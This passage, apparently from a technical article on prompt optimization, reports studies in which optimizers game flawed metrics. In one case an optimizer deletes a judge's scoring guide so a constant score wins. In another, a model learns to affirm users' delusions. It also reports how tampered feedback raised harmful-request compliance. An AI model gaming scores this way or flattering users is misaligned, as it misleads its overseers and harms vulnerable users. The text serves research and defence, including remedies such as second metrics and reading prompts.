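There is also an argument for testing models with untuned prompts. Someone who types a question into a chat window hasn't tuned it on 200 labelled examples, so a tuned score overstates what that person will get. A prompt tuned to a benchmark may also contain instructions that serve only its scoring program, such as the style rules GEPA produced for financial analysis. Sadjoli and colleagues accept that a shared prompt suits an evaluation of the model alone, but recommend tuning when the aim is to choose a model for an application. A company that builds a chat product may need a tuned score for the prompts it controls and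 an untuned score for those its users type.

A low score with one untuned prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The small model Mistral-7B solved 9% of Thakur and colleagues' hard maths problems with the original wording, but 46.6% when success with any wording counted. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so 46.6% is too high as a measure of skill, but 9% may well be too low. This matters most when testers want to rule out a dangerous ability, because someone who wants to use it can keep trying prompts. Even a tuned score is only a lower limit, because a search can miss a better prompt, as it did with the competition maths problems in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Testers should report the score with a plain prompt, the score after tuning and how hard they searched.

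### How optimizers exploit flawed metrics

An optimizer keeps any change that raises the score, even for the wrong reason. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that it can happen whether a system changes a model's weights, picks among its outputs or rewrites its prompt.

A second paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), reports on months of running prompt optimizers for contract review and similar work. In one case, an optimizer was rewriting the instructions of an LLM judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The aim was to bring the judge's ratings closer to reference scores, from which they initially differed by an average of 0.96. The optimizer replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote rambling prose with no ratings, and the software around it filled in a 3 every time.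 Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores on average than the judge's real ratings had been, the average error fell to 0.92 and the optimizer selected the broken prompt.

Every part of that system worked as its designers intended. The optimizer had found a weakness in the scoring, and nothing in the system checked whether the winning prompt made sense. In another case, a wrong label led an optimizer to delete correct legal rules from a prompt to make the output match the label. Wahi's evidence is one engineer's account of mostly small test sets, so it can't show how common such failures are.

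A controlled experiment by Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested what happens when the metric is wrong on purpose. They ran GEPA on three tasks:

- **Questions with hints.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the metric rewarded that answer.
- **Users with delusions.** The model had to respond to a false belief. The metric rewarded agreement if the user's history showed a trusting attitude to AI, and sensible advice if it didn't.
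- **Word chains.** The model had to link two words through common phrases and list possible faults in its own answer. An LLM judge read the whole response, so admitting a fault could lower the score.

Biddulph and Carroll scored the outputs with both the flawed metric and one that reflected what they wanted. GEPA generally raised the first score and lowered the second. For instance, the model learned to tell trusting users that their delusions were true.

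Most of these runs gave the optimizer model an unusual instruction to look for ways to exploit the metric. Without it, the models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) seemed to avoid suggesting such tricks. The experiment therefore shows more about what an optimizer can do with a bad metric than about what it will usually do. But avoiding deliberate tricks wouldn't have helped in Wahi's case, where the optimizer could benefit from the metric's weakness without detecting it.

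### Tampered feedback

Someone could also corrupt the scores deliberately. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested this risk with TextGrad and GPT-4.1. They measured the percentage of harmful test requests that the model carried out at the start and at the worst point in 50 rounds of optimization.

Harmful requests in the training data did not by themselves make the model less safe when the metric measured general helpfulness. The model carried out 7% of harmful requests at the start and never more than 5% afterwards, apparently because the optimizer model responded to the requests by adding safety instructions. False feedback raised the figure to 54%, and a second optimizer gave almost the same result. A weaker kind of tampering, which didn't require control of the metric, raised the figure to 30%.

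Even without tampering, the figure reached 24% and 27% with two other metrics, one of which measured only correctness. Zhao and colleagues think the helpfulness metric protected the system because it also rewarded harmlessness to some extent. These conditions were extreme, since every training request was harmful. When only a tenth were harmful, the weaker kind of tampering still raised the figure to 18%.

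One defence marks the users' text more clearly, so that the optimizer model is less likely to mistake it for feedback. With this defence, the weaker kind of tampering caused an increase of 7 points instead of 23, and the helpfulness score didn't fall. Companies that optimize prompts on customer conversations also need to control who can write to the feedback, because a reviewer can't easily tell from a bare number that anything is wrong.

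### Which remedies work

The most direct way to check for a flawed metric is to score the results on a second metric that the optimizer doesn't use. In Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues' glossary test, for example, the optimized prompts led to more inserted terms, but there was no clear difference in how close the translations were to human ones. Optimizing for a metric also didn't always produce the best score on it. With two models, tuning for an LLM judge's rating gave better results on the standard translation metrics than tuning for those metrics did.

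Using two metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. A second LLM judge may overrate the same confident-sounding outputs as the first, so a simple program or a person who reads 30 outputs is often a better second check. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for cases where independent metrics strongly disagree, but they didn't test this.

Testing on examples held back from the search protects against luck and overfitting, but it doesn't fix a flawed metric. Biddulph and Carroll's exploits still worked on new examples. A held-out test is more useful if it also covers things the search didn't score, such as reworded questions, rare but serious cases and repeated runs. Wahi adds test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Wahi also uses fixed rules to reject any change that fails a mechanical check, even if an LLM judge approves it. A rule that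 every response must contain a rating would have stopped the placeholder prompt.

Reading the final prompt takes little effort and can reveal faults that scores don't. Anyone who read Wahi's winning prompt would have seen that the scoring guide was gone. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiment, prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the trick in plain language. A language model detected the cheating more often from these prompts than from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same flawed metrics. Deleting the instructions that described the trick reduced the cheating and improved results on the better metric. This gives prompt optimization an advantage over changing a model's weights, which nobody can read or edit in this way.

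Reading a prompt doesn't always reveal bad behaviour, though. The program that deleted the instructions had been told which trick to look for, and a busy engineer may not recognize one. A few prompts produced the bad behaviour without describing it. A model may also have a fault already, without any instruction in the prompt. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticized its own answers, whatever prompt it was given. Long prompts make these problems harder to spot, so Biddulph and Carroll also had a language model remove the parts that didn't affect the score. This often made a prompt much shorter.

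Developers also need to retest prompts after every model update. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that compliance fell in 22.9% of prompt-requirement combinations across the updates they studied. They recommend keeping a full list of requirements, including those the prompt doesn't state, and checking all of them whenever the model or the prompt changes. This takes more work than checking a single score, but it would have caught GPT-4o's lapse on skimmable text. Optimized prompts need the same checks, especially since some of their gains have disappeared or reversed on other models.

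To check whether an optimized prompt gives a clear gain over the starting prompt, a developer can run both several times on the same held-out examples. If the gap between their scores is no larger than the variation between runs of one prompt, the developer should keep the starting prompt.

An unclear gain isn't worth much, because a new prompt also has drawbacks. It is usually longer, and each extra instruction can make the model less likely to follow another. People also know less about how it behaves in untested cases. If one sentence in the optimized prompt plainly states a real requirement, the developer can copy it into the old prompt and test the result.
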